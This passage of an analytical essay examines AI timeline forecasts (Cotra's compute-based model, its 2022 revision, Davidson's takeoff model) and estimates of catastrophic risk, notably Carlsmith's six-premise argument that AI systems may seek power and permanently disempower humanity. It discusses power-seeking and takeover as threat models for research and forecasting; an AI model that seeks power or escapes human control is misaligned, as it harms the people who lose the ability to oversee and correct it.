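The probability for a given year is the share of the weighted distribution that falls at or below that year's effective compute. Cotra's model gave TAI a 7.7 percent chance by 2030 and 9.1 percent by 2031, which people usually round to 10 percent. It gave about 17 percent by 2036, though Cotra stated 15 percent. The median was 2052, or roughly 2050 in her summary, and the probability by 2100 was almost 80 percent. These are probabilities that somebody could afford to train TAI, and building it might take a few more years.

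A simplified example, which isn't Cotra's own calculation, shows how much depends on the growth rate. Suppose that TAI needs exactly twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3, and that effective compute grows by the same factor *g* every year. Then:

years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀ *g*

If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, TAI becomes affordable in about 22 years, around 2042, compared with about 12 years, around 2032, if it grows 10.7-fold a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's forecasts amount to the slower rate, but effective compute actually grew at the faster one, based on data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

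Even with the slower rate, the example gives a date ten years before Cotra's median. One reason is that effective compute in her model grows more slowly once spending levels off. At 2.5-fold a year, the same twelve orders of magnitude would take 30 years, which gives 2050. The other reason is that Cotra didn't know the size of the gap. She gave a 10 percent chance that no amount of computation in her range would be enough. To reach a 50 percent chance overall, effective compute has to be sufficient in more than half of the remaining cases, and some of those require an increase of far more than twelve orders of magnitude.

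### The revision of August 2022

Two years later, almost four months before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra published new estimates. She gave TAI a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. Her median had moved from 2050 to 2040, and her odds of TAI by 2036 had roughly tripled, from 15:85 to 35:65.

She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, which should be easier than automating every field. If researchers were ten years away from a model that can do science, AI systems that made machine-learning research progress ten times faster would get them there in one year.

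One reader objected that this assumes a shortage of researchers. Experiments on large models also need a lot of computing time, and an automated researcher has to wait for the results just as a human does. If chips are the main bottleneck, a tenfold increase in research labour may speed up progress only a little. Two benchmark results that later impressed Cotra give the objection some support, because they came from fairly simple techniques and huge amounts of computation. The objection weakens her first reason, but even a modest speed-up would bring the date forward.

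Her second reason concerned how efficiently TAI would have to learn. Cotra had favoured longer horizons in 2020 partly because she thought it would have to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do. Training a model to do that might require many complete episodes of learning something difficult, each as long as a human would need. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that this could be done with less training than she had assumed. GPT-3 can pick up a pattern from a few examples, but a person can do that in a few seconds, so it doesn't show that a model can master an unfamiliar skill over many hours.

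She had changed her view of whether TAI needed such an ability at all. A model that automates AI research could learn inefficiently, because it would have an enormous supply of code to learn from. Developers could draw on public code, their own companies' code and records of programmers' keystrokes. Most of the thinking behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that produced it. Such a model could later help develop models that learn new things efficiently.

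Third, she added an explicit anchor for a language model like GPT-3 scaled up to about the size of a brain. Her short-horizon anchor had assumed an average of about 32 seconds per data point, but a language model needs only about one second. This cuts the required computation by a factor of 32, which would bring the date forward by almost three years in the simplified example with 3.6-fold growth.

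The fourth reason was that AI progress might speed up further progress. In 2020 Cotra had simply extended past trends in hardware and algorithms. But if AI products made money, companies would invest more in research than those trends implied, and early AI systems might do some of the research.

Only the next two reasons were about what AI systems had done since the report. Deep learning, the use of large neural networks, had kept improving with scale instead of stalling. Cotra had already given this approach an 80 percent chance of working, so this raised her confidence only modestly. Progress had also been faster than forecasters predicted on some benchmarks, including a test of competition mathematics and a broad exam of academic knowledge. She wasn't sure how much weight to give this, and thought she might be giving it too little.

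Her last reason was that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She was off by factors of about 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply together, so the starting point should have been nearly ten times higher. In the simplified example, this correction makes the date a little under two years earlier.

Cotra also had reasons to expect a longer wait, though she considered them much weaker. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that to make the best use of computation, training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to that number raised to the power of 0.8. She had set the size of her model by comparison with the brain, so a model of that size now seemed to need more data and therefore more computation.

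Several readers thought she had this backwards, because Chinchilla showed how to get better results from the same computation, and anyone who preferred the old method could still use it. If TAI must have as many parameters as Cotra's brain comparison implies, the finding means that training it takes more computation. But if TAI only has to reach a certain level of performance, a smaller model trained on more data might do, and training would take less. The second assumption seems more natural, because a brain can't easily get more data. An animal would have to live longer or take in information faster, so brains may have evolved to be larger than an AI model needs to be.

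Cotra was also surprised that language models hadn't led to more useful products, such as assistants that could write emails or do simple shopping, or coding tools that people liked more than Codex, OpenAI's programming model. This reason for caution became much weaker when ChatGPT came out soon afterwards.

Most of the revision came from rethinking the model. Someone could have thought of the lower bar, the form of learning that needed less compute, the language-model anchor and the feedback from investment in 2020, and the correction to computing prices was about 2020 itself. Cotra attributed the changes largely to more thought and conversation, and less to events in the world. The revision is therefore weak evidence that AI progress had sped up, though the new forecast may still have been better. It also suggests that her original date was less certain than a 169-page report might imply,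 since rethinking its assumptions could move the median by ten years.

The new probabilities were rough too. Cotra put the 10 percent mark at about 2026. That leaves only five percentage points for the four years to 2030, followed by twenty points for the six years after that. Readers couldn't see why the chance should dip in the late 2020s, and some suggested moving the 10 percent mark to 2027 or 2028. They were also puzzled by the 2040s, when the yearly chance drops from almost 4 percent to 1 percent. Cotra had an answer for that decade. Spending on training was rising fast from a low base and couldn't keep doing so, and each year adds less to the probability once spending slows. One critic accepted this, but replied that her figures made sense only for someone fairly sure that the slowdown would come right around 2040. She called the numbers volatile and the business of producing them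 stressful. (She also thought that in theory the update should shift money toward AI from areas such as biological risk.)

### Objections to the method

People had been comparing computers with brains to forecast AI for decades before Cotra. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and by 1999 had changed this to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Cotra added an explicit estimate of the computation needed for training, along with algorithmic progress, and got 2050. These dates span forty years, so the method's results clearly depend a lot on the judgment of the person using it.

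Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of AI, thought the whole approach was mistaken. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he saw no reason to trust the anchors, because a brain and an AI system may use computation in very different ways. He also expected someone to discover a new way of building AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. In 1900, no amount of extra engine power would have produced an aeroplane, because nobody knew how to build one, but by 1920 people did. Cotra allowed for steady algorithmic progress, but such discoveries don't happen at a steady rate.

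The anchors matter less than one might expect because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, there was no sign of a new paradigm as of 2026. The main break in the trend since Cotra's report came around 2024, when developers began to let models do more computation while answering a question. This change was important, but it built on existing language models rather than replacing them.

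Another of Yudkowsky's arguments has held up better. If deep learning wasn't going to produce AGI until the 2050s, many clever people would spend the decades before then looking for something faster, and some of them would probably succeed. So AGI should come before the 2050s, either because deep learning works sooner than Cotra thought or because something else does. This argument doesn't give a particular date, and it relies on a judgment about how inventive researchers are. But it does show a real bias in her model, which allows for a delay if current methods fail and new ones are needed, while giving new methods little chance of bringing AGI forward.

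Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, complained that the model's complexity hid a simple assumption. If computing power keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, in line with Moore's law, then developers will eventually be able to afford any requirement, even a rerun of evolution. All the work on brains and genomes would then add nothing of substance to the claim that Moore's law will continue. Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast has background conditions, and that Cotra's model is still useful because it estimates *when* computing power will be sufficient.

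The reply seems right, at least for the period so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* puts the doubling time for computation per dollar at 2.95 years for the best graphics chips, and at 2.3 years for a wider set of chips measured at the lower numerical precision common in AI. Cotra's figure of 2.5 years falls between them. But Nostalgebraist also made what turned out to be a better criticism, remarking in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from a single paper on image recognition and that readers should therefore distrust the results.

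Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, made the related point that Cotra had treated the rates of algorithmic progress and of falling computer prices as single numbers, even though she wasn't sure of either. If she had given each a range, the combined forecast would have been wider, with a higher probability of TAI in the near future. Systematically testing how each rate affected the date might also have shown her where more research was worthwhile.

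Cotra's report doesn't cover outside events that could halt AI research, such as strict regulation, so its dates are closer to a forecast of when TAI becomes possible if nobody stops it. One reader pointed out that this could be the report's largest omission. Governments have tightly restricted nuclear power and human cloning, and factories for advanced chips are expensive and hard to hide. If governments delayed AI by twenty years, the other refinements would matter little.

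### Adding AI that speeds up AI research

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI helps to improve AI. He kept Cotra's approach to estimating how much computation AGI needs, but replaced her fixed trends with a simulated economy in which companies and researchers invest in software, hardware and larger training runs. Once AI systems can do some of the research tasks, more research gets done. This raises effective compute, so the next systems can do more of the tasks. Profits from AI products also attract further investment.

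Davidson mainly wanted to know how fast the last stage would go. He compared the effective compute needed for AI that can do the easiest fifth of cognitive tasks with the amount needed for AI that can do all of them, and simulated how long developers would take to get from the first to the second. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports his result as about three years from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. AI well beyond human ability would follow within another year. This requires no sudden breakthrough, because steady improvements come faster and faster. Like Cotra, he assumed that AGI would come from scaling up and improving current methods, so Yudkowsky's objection about new paradigms applies to him too.

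Including this feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. But AI systems contributed little to AI research in the early 2020s, so the feedback can't explain why AI had already progressed faster than Cotra forecast, and something else in the model had to be wrong.

### Where the error was

John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 and with AI companies' plans for the following years. According to Astral Codex Ten, he found that Cotra and Davidson had been fairly close on spending and on the price of computation, but had not accounted for companies running their training for longer. Their big mistake was on algorithmic progress, which they expected to make computation about 1.3 times as productive each year, when the actual factor was about 3. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* likewise says that better training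 techniques and data make models three times cheaper to develop each year. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date for AGI moved to 2030.

In the simplified example, most of the error comes from the rate of algorithmic progress. At 3.6-fold growth a year, the twelve orders of magnitude take about 22 years. Correcting only algorithmic progress raises growth to about 8.3-fold a year and shortens the wait to 13 years. The remaining corrections raise growth to 10.7-fold and shorten the wait by little more than another year.

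The figure of 3.6 is a little uncertain, because Astral Codex Ten gives it both for the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected and for the growth in physical computation that Epoch observed. Davidson's original interactive model had effective compute growing only about 2.5-fold a year. The conclusion also holds at that rate, since correcting algorithmic progress alone cuts the wait from 30 years to 16, and correcting everything cuts it to 12.

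Cotra's decision to slow down the rate in Hernandez and Brown's study explains only part of this. Their original rate, a halving of the computation needed every 16 months, makes computation about 1.7 times as productive each year, still far less than 3 times. The larger problem was that they had measured progress on matching AlexNet's performance. By 2019, researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that task, while the most advanced AI systems still had plenty of room to improve. Later research showed that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between tasks.

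It is also possible that Cotra unintentionally settled on a date that would sound reasonable to other people, and would have adjusted some other number if her estimate of algorithmic progress had been different. That estimate gives little reason to suspect this. The only other systematic study she found, from 2013, mostly covered tasks outside machine learning and suggested a similar or slightly slower rate, and she told readers how little research she had done. But her 2022 revision contains several reasonable changes that all shorten the timeline, and none directly corrects the rate of algorithmic progress, so she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 by changing any of several other assumptions.

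Cotra discussed such pressures in 2022 and thought they worked in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier judgment look worse, which could lead her to revise too little. But most people around her believed in short timelines and had chosen their careers accordingly, which could lead her to revise too much. She had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although most economists and AI researchers would probably have thought them too early. Outsiders can't determine how much any of this influenced her.

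Crox's check tests the growth rates but not the anchors, because nobody will know how much computation AGI needs until somebody builds it. Davidson's model can also be updated with evidence of what existing systems can do. If AI in the mid-2020s could automate between 1 and 10 percent of the tasks in AI research, AGI probably requires less computation than Davidson assumed. One version of the model therefore cuts the requirement from 10^36 operations to 10^32 and uses growth of about 12-fold a year. In its central scenario, AI automates the whole economy in 2027 or 2028, and its mean date is 2030. At that rate of growth, the lower requirement brings the date forward by less than four years.

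According to Astral Codex Ten, recent evidence has also narrowed down the horizon length. METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete, has found that they can do many tasks that take a person hours. On this view, this rules out the shortest horizon, and horizons of years look unnecessary because people can divide most long projects into shorter ones. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience that goes into each data point in training. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, yet can complete much longer tasks. Their success doesn't show which horizon TAI needs, and if anything it favours the short one.

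The exact requirement matters less when growth is fast. The medium and long horizons differ by a factor of 1,000, which shifts the date by seven and a half years if growth is 2.5-fold a year, but by only about three if it is 10.7-fold. The corrected date of 2030 is more vulnerable to a slowdown, because part of the 10.7-fold growth comes from companies spending much more on training each year, and Cotra was probably right that they can't do this indefinitely.

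## Did estimates of the danger rise as well?

Someone who comes to expect AGI sooner will see a higher total risk by a given year, such as 2040, even if they think AGI is no more dangerous than before. Only conditional risk, the risk if AGI is built, can therefore show whether people became more worried about AI itself. Estimates of conditional risk changed less consistently than estimates of when AGI would arrive. One prominent estimate from Open Philanthropy roughly doubled in about a year, mostly for reasons unrelated to dates. The median answer among machine-learning researchers did not change. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, came to expect transformative AI almost thirty years earlier than he had before, but lowered the upper end of the range of risk he considered reasonable.

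### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) examined one route to catastrophe, in which people build AI systems that make plans in pursuit of goals. Power helps with almost any goal, so systems whose goals conflict with human ones try to gain and keep it, and humans permanently lose control.

The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and have a fairly accurate idea of what they could do with power over people. This is a lower bar than AGI, because a system could meet it and still be worse than people at many jobs.

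Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The last column of the table multiplies them together.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
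| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product matches the "~5%" that Carlsmith reported. This is the total risk by a deadline, so it accounts for the possibility that nobody can build such systems by then. He would have added a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, but he thought his estimate was too imprecise for a difference that small to matter.

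One objection is that splitting the argument into steps produces a low estimate. Yudkowsky (2025) called the report a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy" in an online discussion he started, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. People are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so an argument with more steps gets a lower total. Six steps at 80 percent each come to only 26 percent. People also find it hard to imagine how likely the later steps would seem if the earlier ones had already come true. For example, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, the next premise might seem much more likely than it does now.

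Carlsmith had discussed these biases in the report and added an appendix with fewer premises. He also pointed out that someone who forecasts catastrophe in a single step can overlook how many things have to go wrong. Neither format is clearly better, but if the objection is right, an estimate can rise simply because its author thinks about the question differently.

### How much of his revision came from dates?

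By May 2022, Carlsmith's estimate for 2070 had risen to over 10 percent. He didn't publish new probabilities for the separate premises, but the old ones limit how much of the increase an earlier date can explain. His first premise is a timeline, and the other five together give the conditional risk:

5.1% total risk = 65% for premise 1 × 7.9% conditional risk

If he had become certain that these systems would be feasible by 2070, and had changed nothing else, his total would have been 7.9 percent. To reach 10 percent, the conditional risk has to rise as well:

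| Premise 1 | Conditional risk needed for a total of 10% |
|---|---|
| 65%, as in 2021 | 15.4% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 10% |

The margin is small, though. Premise 2 is partly about whether anybody will build the systems, and if Carlsmith had raised it to certainty too, the total would have been 9.9 percent. His estimate was 6 or 7 percent with his adjustment for other scenarios, and certainty about premise 1 would have raised that to between 9 and 11 percent. So the arithmetic doesn't quite rule out that he changed his mind only about whether such systems would arrive, but he would have had to go from 65 percent to near certainty about an event up to five decades away.

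Carlsmith's own explanation makes that unlikely. In a 2023 essay, he wrote that he had realized soon after the report came out that 5 percent was too low. Combined with his 65 percent estimate on timelines, it implied about an 8 percent risk of catastrophe once such systems existed. When he tried to picture meeting a machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and then billions of such machines, he expected to be far more frightened than that risk would warrant. He was revising his estimate of the risk once the machines exist, and he could have made the same change if he had expected them in 2069.

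The new figure was not necessarily better founded. Carlsmith recognized that fear is a questionable guide. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that the plane will feel more likely to crash once they are on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now because of that. He trusted his future self in this case because his future self would have seen more evidence. He also admitted in the original report that most of his friends and colleagues worried about AI, and that this probably influenced him in ways he couldn't correct for.

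Carlsmith considered whether events between 2021 and 2022 had justified the change. Someone whose beliefs are consistent should give at most a 50 percent chance that their estimate of a probability will later double, because otherwise they should raise it straight away. He thought he might have received enough worrying evidence to justify the increase, or just have been wrong in 2021. If he had been wrong, his revision isn't evidence that AI had become more dangerous. ChatGPT can't have caused the revision, because OpenAI released it six months after he announced the new figure.

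Carlsmith's essay also has an example, suggested by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in which total risk rises although conditional risk doesn't. You are in a boat and think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. You think a waterfall there would have a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. You pass that point without seeing a sign, and your risk rises to 10 percent. You have learned nothing about the size of the waterfall, and because you already thought there probably was one, the news can't raise your risk by much. The same holds for AI over a period as long as fifty years.

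### People whose estimates did not rise

In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 percent each time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' estimated date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier.

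Estimates could have risen slightly without changing the median of 5 percent, because people like round numbers and someone whose estimate rises from 5 to 7 percent may well still write 5. Respondents also disagreed widely. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even so, if ChatGPT and GPT-4 had convinced researchers that advanced AI was twice as dangerous as they had thought, the median should have risen.

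Karnofsky came to expect transformative AI much sooner, but his upper estimate of the risk of an AI takeover fell. In late 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anybody who put the odds of a takeover under 10 percent or over 90 percent. He gave no deadline and was weighing the difficulties of controlling very capable AI against the reasons for hope, so the range is probably conditional on such AI being built. Three years later, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he thought the top of a similar range would be lower, perhaps around 50 percent. In November 2021 he had given transformative AI an even chance by 2060 and at least a 10 percent chance by 2036. By the time of the later discussion he thought it more likely than not by about 2031.

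These ranges describe the opinions Karnofsky considered reasonable, so they don't show his own best guess. But someone can become more hopeful about AI and still have good reason to expect a catastrophe sooner. If Karnofsky's conditional risk had halved while his probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 10 to 50 percent, his total risk by 2036 would still have been two and a half times as high as before.

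Other people who worked on AI risk reported that their estimates of the danger had not changed as timelines shortened. A researcher whose former institute had received money from Open Philanthropy wrote in the same discussion that he had long thought catastrophe fairly unlikely and still did, because there had been little real evidence either way. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote that his own analysis had led to the same conclusion since 2010, that if anybody builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, it will probably kill or disempower everyone. He was more agnostic once he took other people's opinions into account.

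Participants in the discussion also doubted that Carlsmith's 5 percent had ever been typical of Open Philanthropy. The researcher put the organization's view in 2020 at about 10 percent, if it had to be a single figure. Another participant thought that most of the staff who worked on AI risk grants had higher estimates than Carlsmith. They were recalling this years later, in answer to an accusation that the organization had been too complacent. But if they are right, Carlsmith's revision brought him closer to what his colleagues already believed, and the funder's view of the danger changed less than his rise from 5 to over 10 percent suggests.

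### Experts and superforecasters

Estimates from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) were much lower. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, AI experts put the total risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, so an AI takeover that left most people alive wouldn't count.

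The experts' figure is about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The experts also thought AGI more likely this century, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap in risk, so they may also have thought AGI more dangerous. Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, would state by 2100 that AGI existed. The AI experts put it at 87 percent and the superforecasters at 75 percent, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023).

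Dividing total risk by the probability of arrival gives a rough estimate of the risk conditional on arrival for several groups. The table includes Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters who also published estimates at about that time, and the superforecasters whom the company Good Judgment asked in 2023 to review Carlsmith's six premises.

| Forecasters | Total risk | Probability that the AI arrives | Implied conditional risk |
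|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38%, extinction by 2100 | 75% | 0.5% |
| Good Judgment reviewers, 2023 | 1%, existential catastrophe by 2070 | 80% | 1.3% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 3%, extinction by 2100 | 87% | 3.4% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5.1%, existential catastrophe by 2070 | 65% | 7.9% |
| Samotsvety, 2022–2023 | 25%, AI takeover by 2100 | 81% | 31% |

The probabilities of arrival all lie between 65 and 87 percent, while the implied conditional risks differ by a factor of about sixty. Some of that spread comes from the definitions, since a takeover doesn't have to end in extinction. The last column is also approximate, because the totals and the probabilities of arrival are medians from separate questions, and only five AI experts answered the one about Bostrom. Still, over fifty years or more, these forecasters disagree much more about what AI would do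 than about whether it will arrive.

For example, the Good Judgment reviewers thought the AI systems Carlsmith described were more likely to be feasible by 2070 than he did, and they also gave higher probabilities to his second and third premises. But their overall estimate was a fifth of his, because they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI systems which had done enormous damage would go on to disempower humanity, while he gave it 40 percent. He read their arguments and changed his mind only slightly.

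Their answers also support the complaint about long chains of premises. On a separate question, they gave a 6 percent chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. That is more than four times the conditional risk implied by their answers to Carlsmith's premises. The later deadline may account for some of the difference, but it could account for all of it only if the risk between 2070 and 2200 were very high.

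Discussion did not bring the two sides together either. In a later exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute convened a concerned group, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and a sceptical group, who put it at 0.12 percent. The groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to close the gap by only about 5 percent. An impressive new model can lead someone to expect AGI sooner within a week of its release, but it may give them very little evidence about whether AGI would turn against people.

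### Why date and danger cannot be fully separated

Even if we knew all of someone's estimates, we couldn't divide an increase in the total neatly between shorter timelines and greater danger. Suppose Carlsmith's 2022 total was exactly 10 percent, and that he had raised premise 1 to 80 percent and the conditional risk to 12.5 percent. (He didn't publish these two figures.) Changing premise 1 first raises the total from 5.1 to 6.3 percent, so the timeline explains about a quarter of the increase. Changing the conditional risk first raises the total to 8.1 percent, so the timeline explains the remaining 1.9 points, or almost two fifths. The split depends on the order because the two figures are multiplied together, and neither order is more correct.

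Conditional risk is an average over the possible arrival dates of advanced AI. If the risk depends on the date, a shorter timeline changes that average even when the estimated risk for each date stays the same.

Carlsmith's report contains several reasons to think that earlier AI would be more dangerous. He gave the third premise a probability of only 40 percent, partly because fifty years is a long time to learn how to build systems that don't seek power. He also expected smaller failures to serve as warnings before anything caused a trillion dollars of damage, and people need time to act on a warning. He feared that careless developers would deploy risky systems first and that others would follow to keep up. A shorter timeline leaves less time to agree on rules that would prevent this.

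But earlier AI could also be safer, because it would probably resemble today's systems. Carlsmith notes that timelines affect how much people can learn about future risks from the systems they have now. If AGI arrives in 2032, researchers will probably have spent years testing their safety methods on similar systems, whereas an AGI that arrives in 2065 may work in a way nobody has yet thought of. Language models also write out much of their intermediate reasoning in ordinary words, so people can check it for signs of bad intentions, although the text may not accurately show how the model reached its answer. Carlsmith recalls that he once failed to imagine that people would simply be able to talk to advanced AI and be understood. A system that understands what people want won't necessarily do it, but it is less likely to cause a disaster by taking an instruction too literally.

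It is hard to tell from forecasts which effect is larger. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk, to over 1.5 percent, when they assumed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. They may have done so without considering early AI more dangerous. In a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI, defined there as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, only a 13 percent chance of arriving by 2070. Assuming that it arrives removes most of their doubt about whether there will be any danger at all, which alone could raise their estimate almost eightfold. The assumption also leaves at least thirty years before 2100 in which something could go wrong, whereas AI that arrived in 2095 would leave only five.

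A single event can also affect both estimates. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80 percent sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be frighteningly capable. Beforehand, they put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't, for a total of 18 percent. When the model appears, alarm leads them to raise their estimate to 50 percent. If they could have predicted that reaction, and thought it reasonable, their earlier total should have been 42 percent. This person had expected the model and had only underestimated how dangerous it would seem to them. But an observer who saw a new model, a shorter timeline and a higher estimate of danger might mistakenly conclude that the shorter timeline had caused the alarm.

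Because of these connections, an earlier date could indirectly explain some of the increase in Carlsmith's conditional risk, although he didn't give that as a reason. The machine-learning researchers, by contrast, moved their estimate for HLMI thirteen years earlier but left their estimate of the danger at 5 percent. If they believe that less time to prepare makes AI more dangerous, something else must have reassured them by about the same amount. It seems more likely that many of them answered the two questions without connecting them.

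## Why would a nearer date make AI work more urgent?

A nearer date for AGI doesn't automatically make work on AI risk more valuable. A longtermist may already be sure that AGI will arrive this century and think it equally dangerous whenever it comes. For them, moving the expected date from 2065 to 2035 leaves the century's total risk unchanged. It also hardly changes the amount at stake, because thirty years are negligible next to the rest of the future. Today's work becomes more valuable to them only if it does more to prevent a catastrophe in 2035 than one in 2065.

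The value of one more unit of work today, such as a year of a researcher's time, is a sum over the years *t* in which advanced AI might arrive:

value of a unit of work today = Σ *p*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) × *s*(*t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that advanced AI arrives in year *t*, *r*(*t*) is the risk if it arrives then, and *s*(*t*) is the share of that risk that today's work removes. A shorter timeline moves probability from later years to earlier ones, so it raises the total risk that today's work removes only if *r* × *s* is larger for the earlier years.

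Suppose that AI will arrive in either 10 or 30 years, and that the chance of the early date rises from 20 to 50 percent. If *r* × *s* is 1 for the late date, the effect depends on its size for the early one:

| Effect of today's work if AI arrives early, compared with late | Value when early arrival has a 20% chance | Value when it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as much | 1.4 | 2.0 |
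| The same | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half as much | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The first entry, for example, is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1. Even in the top row, the value rises by only 43 percent, or about a third of a point on 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale. It could never rise more than 2.5-fold in this example, because early arrival has become only 2.5 times as likely. Someone who used to give early arrival a 2 percent chance has more room to change their mind. (The same sum works for real forecasts such as Cotra's, which spread the probability over many years.)

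The conditional risk alone could put someone in the top row. If early arrival is three times as dangerous as late arrival, work that removes the same share of the risk in both cases does three times as much good in the early one. But most of the debate has been about how large a share of the risk work can remove in each case.

### Fewer people will have worked on the problem

In 2015, almost everyone who thought about AI safety believed AI was much more likely to arrive late than early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that early arrival might deserve more attention anyway. He reasoned that nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe, even to within a factor of ten, so the chance of success should rise by roughly the same amount each time the total work doubles. One more unit of work then adds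 to that chance an amount proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work done by the time AI arrives. If AI arrives soon, *x* is small and each unit matters more.

Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within twenty years and "later" as the fifty years after that. He compared work aimed at each:

value of work for soon ÷ value of work for later = odds of soon against later × relative usefulness of today's work × (total work by later ÷ total work by soon)

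He then asked colleagues for estimates. Their median answers were 0.22 for the odds, 1.5 for usefulness and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. On these figures, work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. The answers varied so much that this is only a rough indication. Multiplying the lowest answers gives about 0.1, and the highest about 150.

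The total amount of work matters here, not who does it first. Someone who starts early can pick the easiest parts of the problem, but that leaves harder parts for everyone else, so the advantage largely cancels out. The argument favours focusing on scenarios in which few other people will have time to help.

Whether a nearer date makes work more urgent also depends on how the probability of success rises with preparation. If each doubling of work always raises it by the same amount, no scenario is hopeless. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) instead assumed an S-shaped curve, on which extra preparation does little when the world is either very badly or already well prepared. On their curve, a small improvement in preparation raises the probability of success, *Q*, in proportion to *Q* × (1 − *Q*). If the chance of success is 2 percent with early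 arrival and 50 percent with late arrival, the same improvement raises it about thirteen times as much in the late case. If the chances are 50 and 98 percent, the improvement raises it about thirteen times as much in the early case.

People who are extremely pessimistic about early AI therefore have a reason to put less effort into preparing for it, even though they may be the most alarmed by a short timeline. They can resist this conclusion if they think preparation is much easier to improve when few people have worked on it, but they need to argue for that separately.

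### Today's systems may resemble the dangerous ones

In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord considered when to do different kinds of work. He expected most of the risk from AI to come 25 to 35 years later, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He thought it was hard to tell that far ahead which work would be useful. Somebody who spent a decade on AI safety might later find that a different part of the problem mattered more, that ordinary AI research would have solved their part anyway, or that policy was a better approach. He found it plausible that specific research done then would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

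If AGI comes sooner, it is more likely to resemble the systems researchers can already study, which weakens one reason to delay AI work. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1 and 30 percent of 2022's language-model research would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050.

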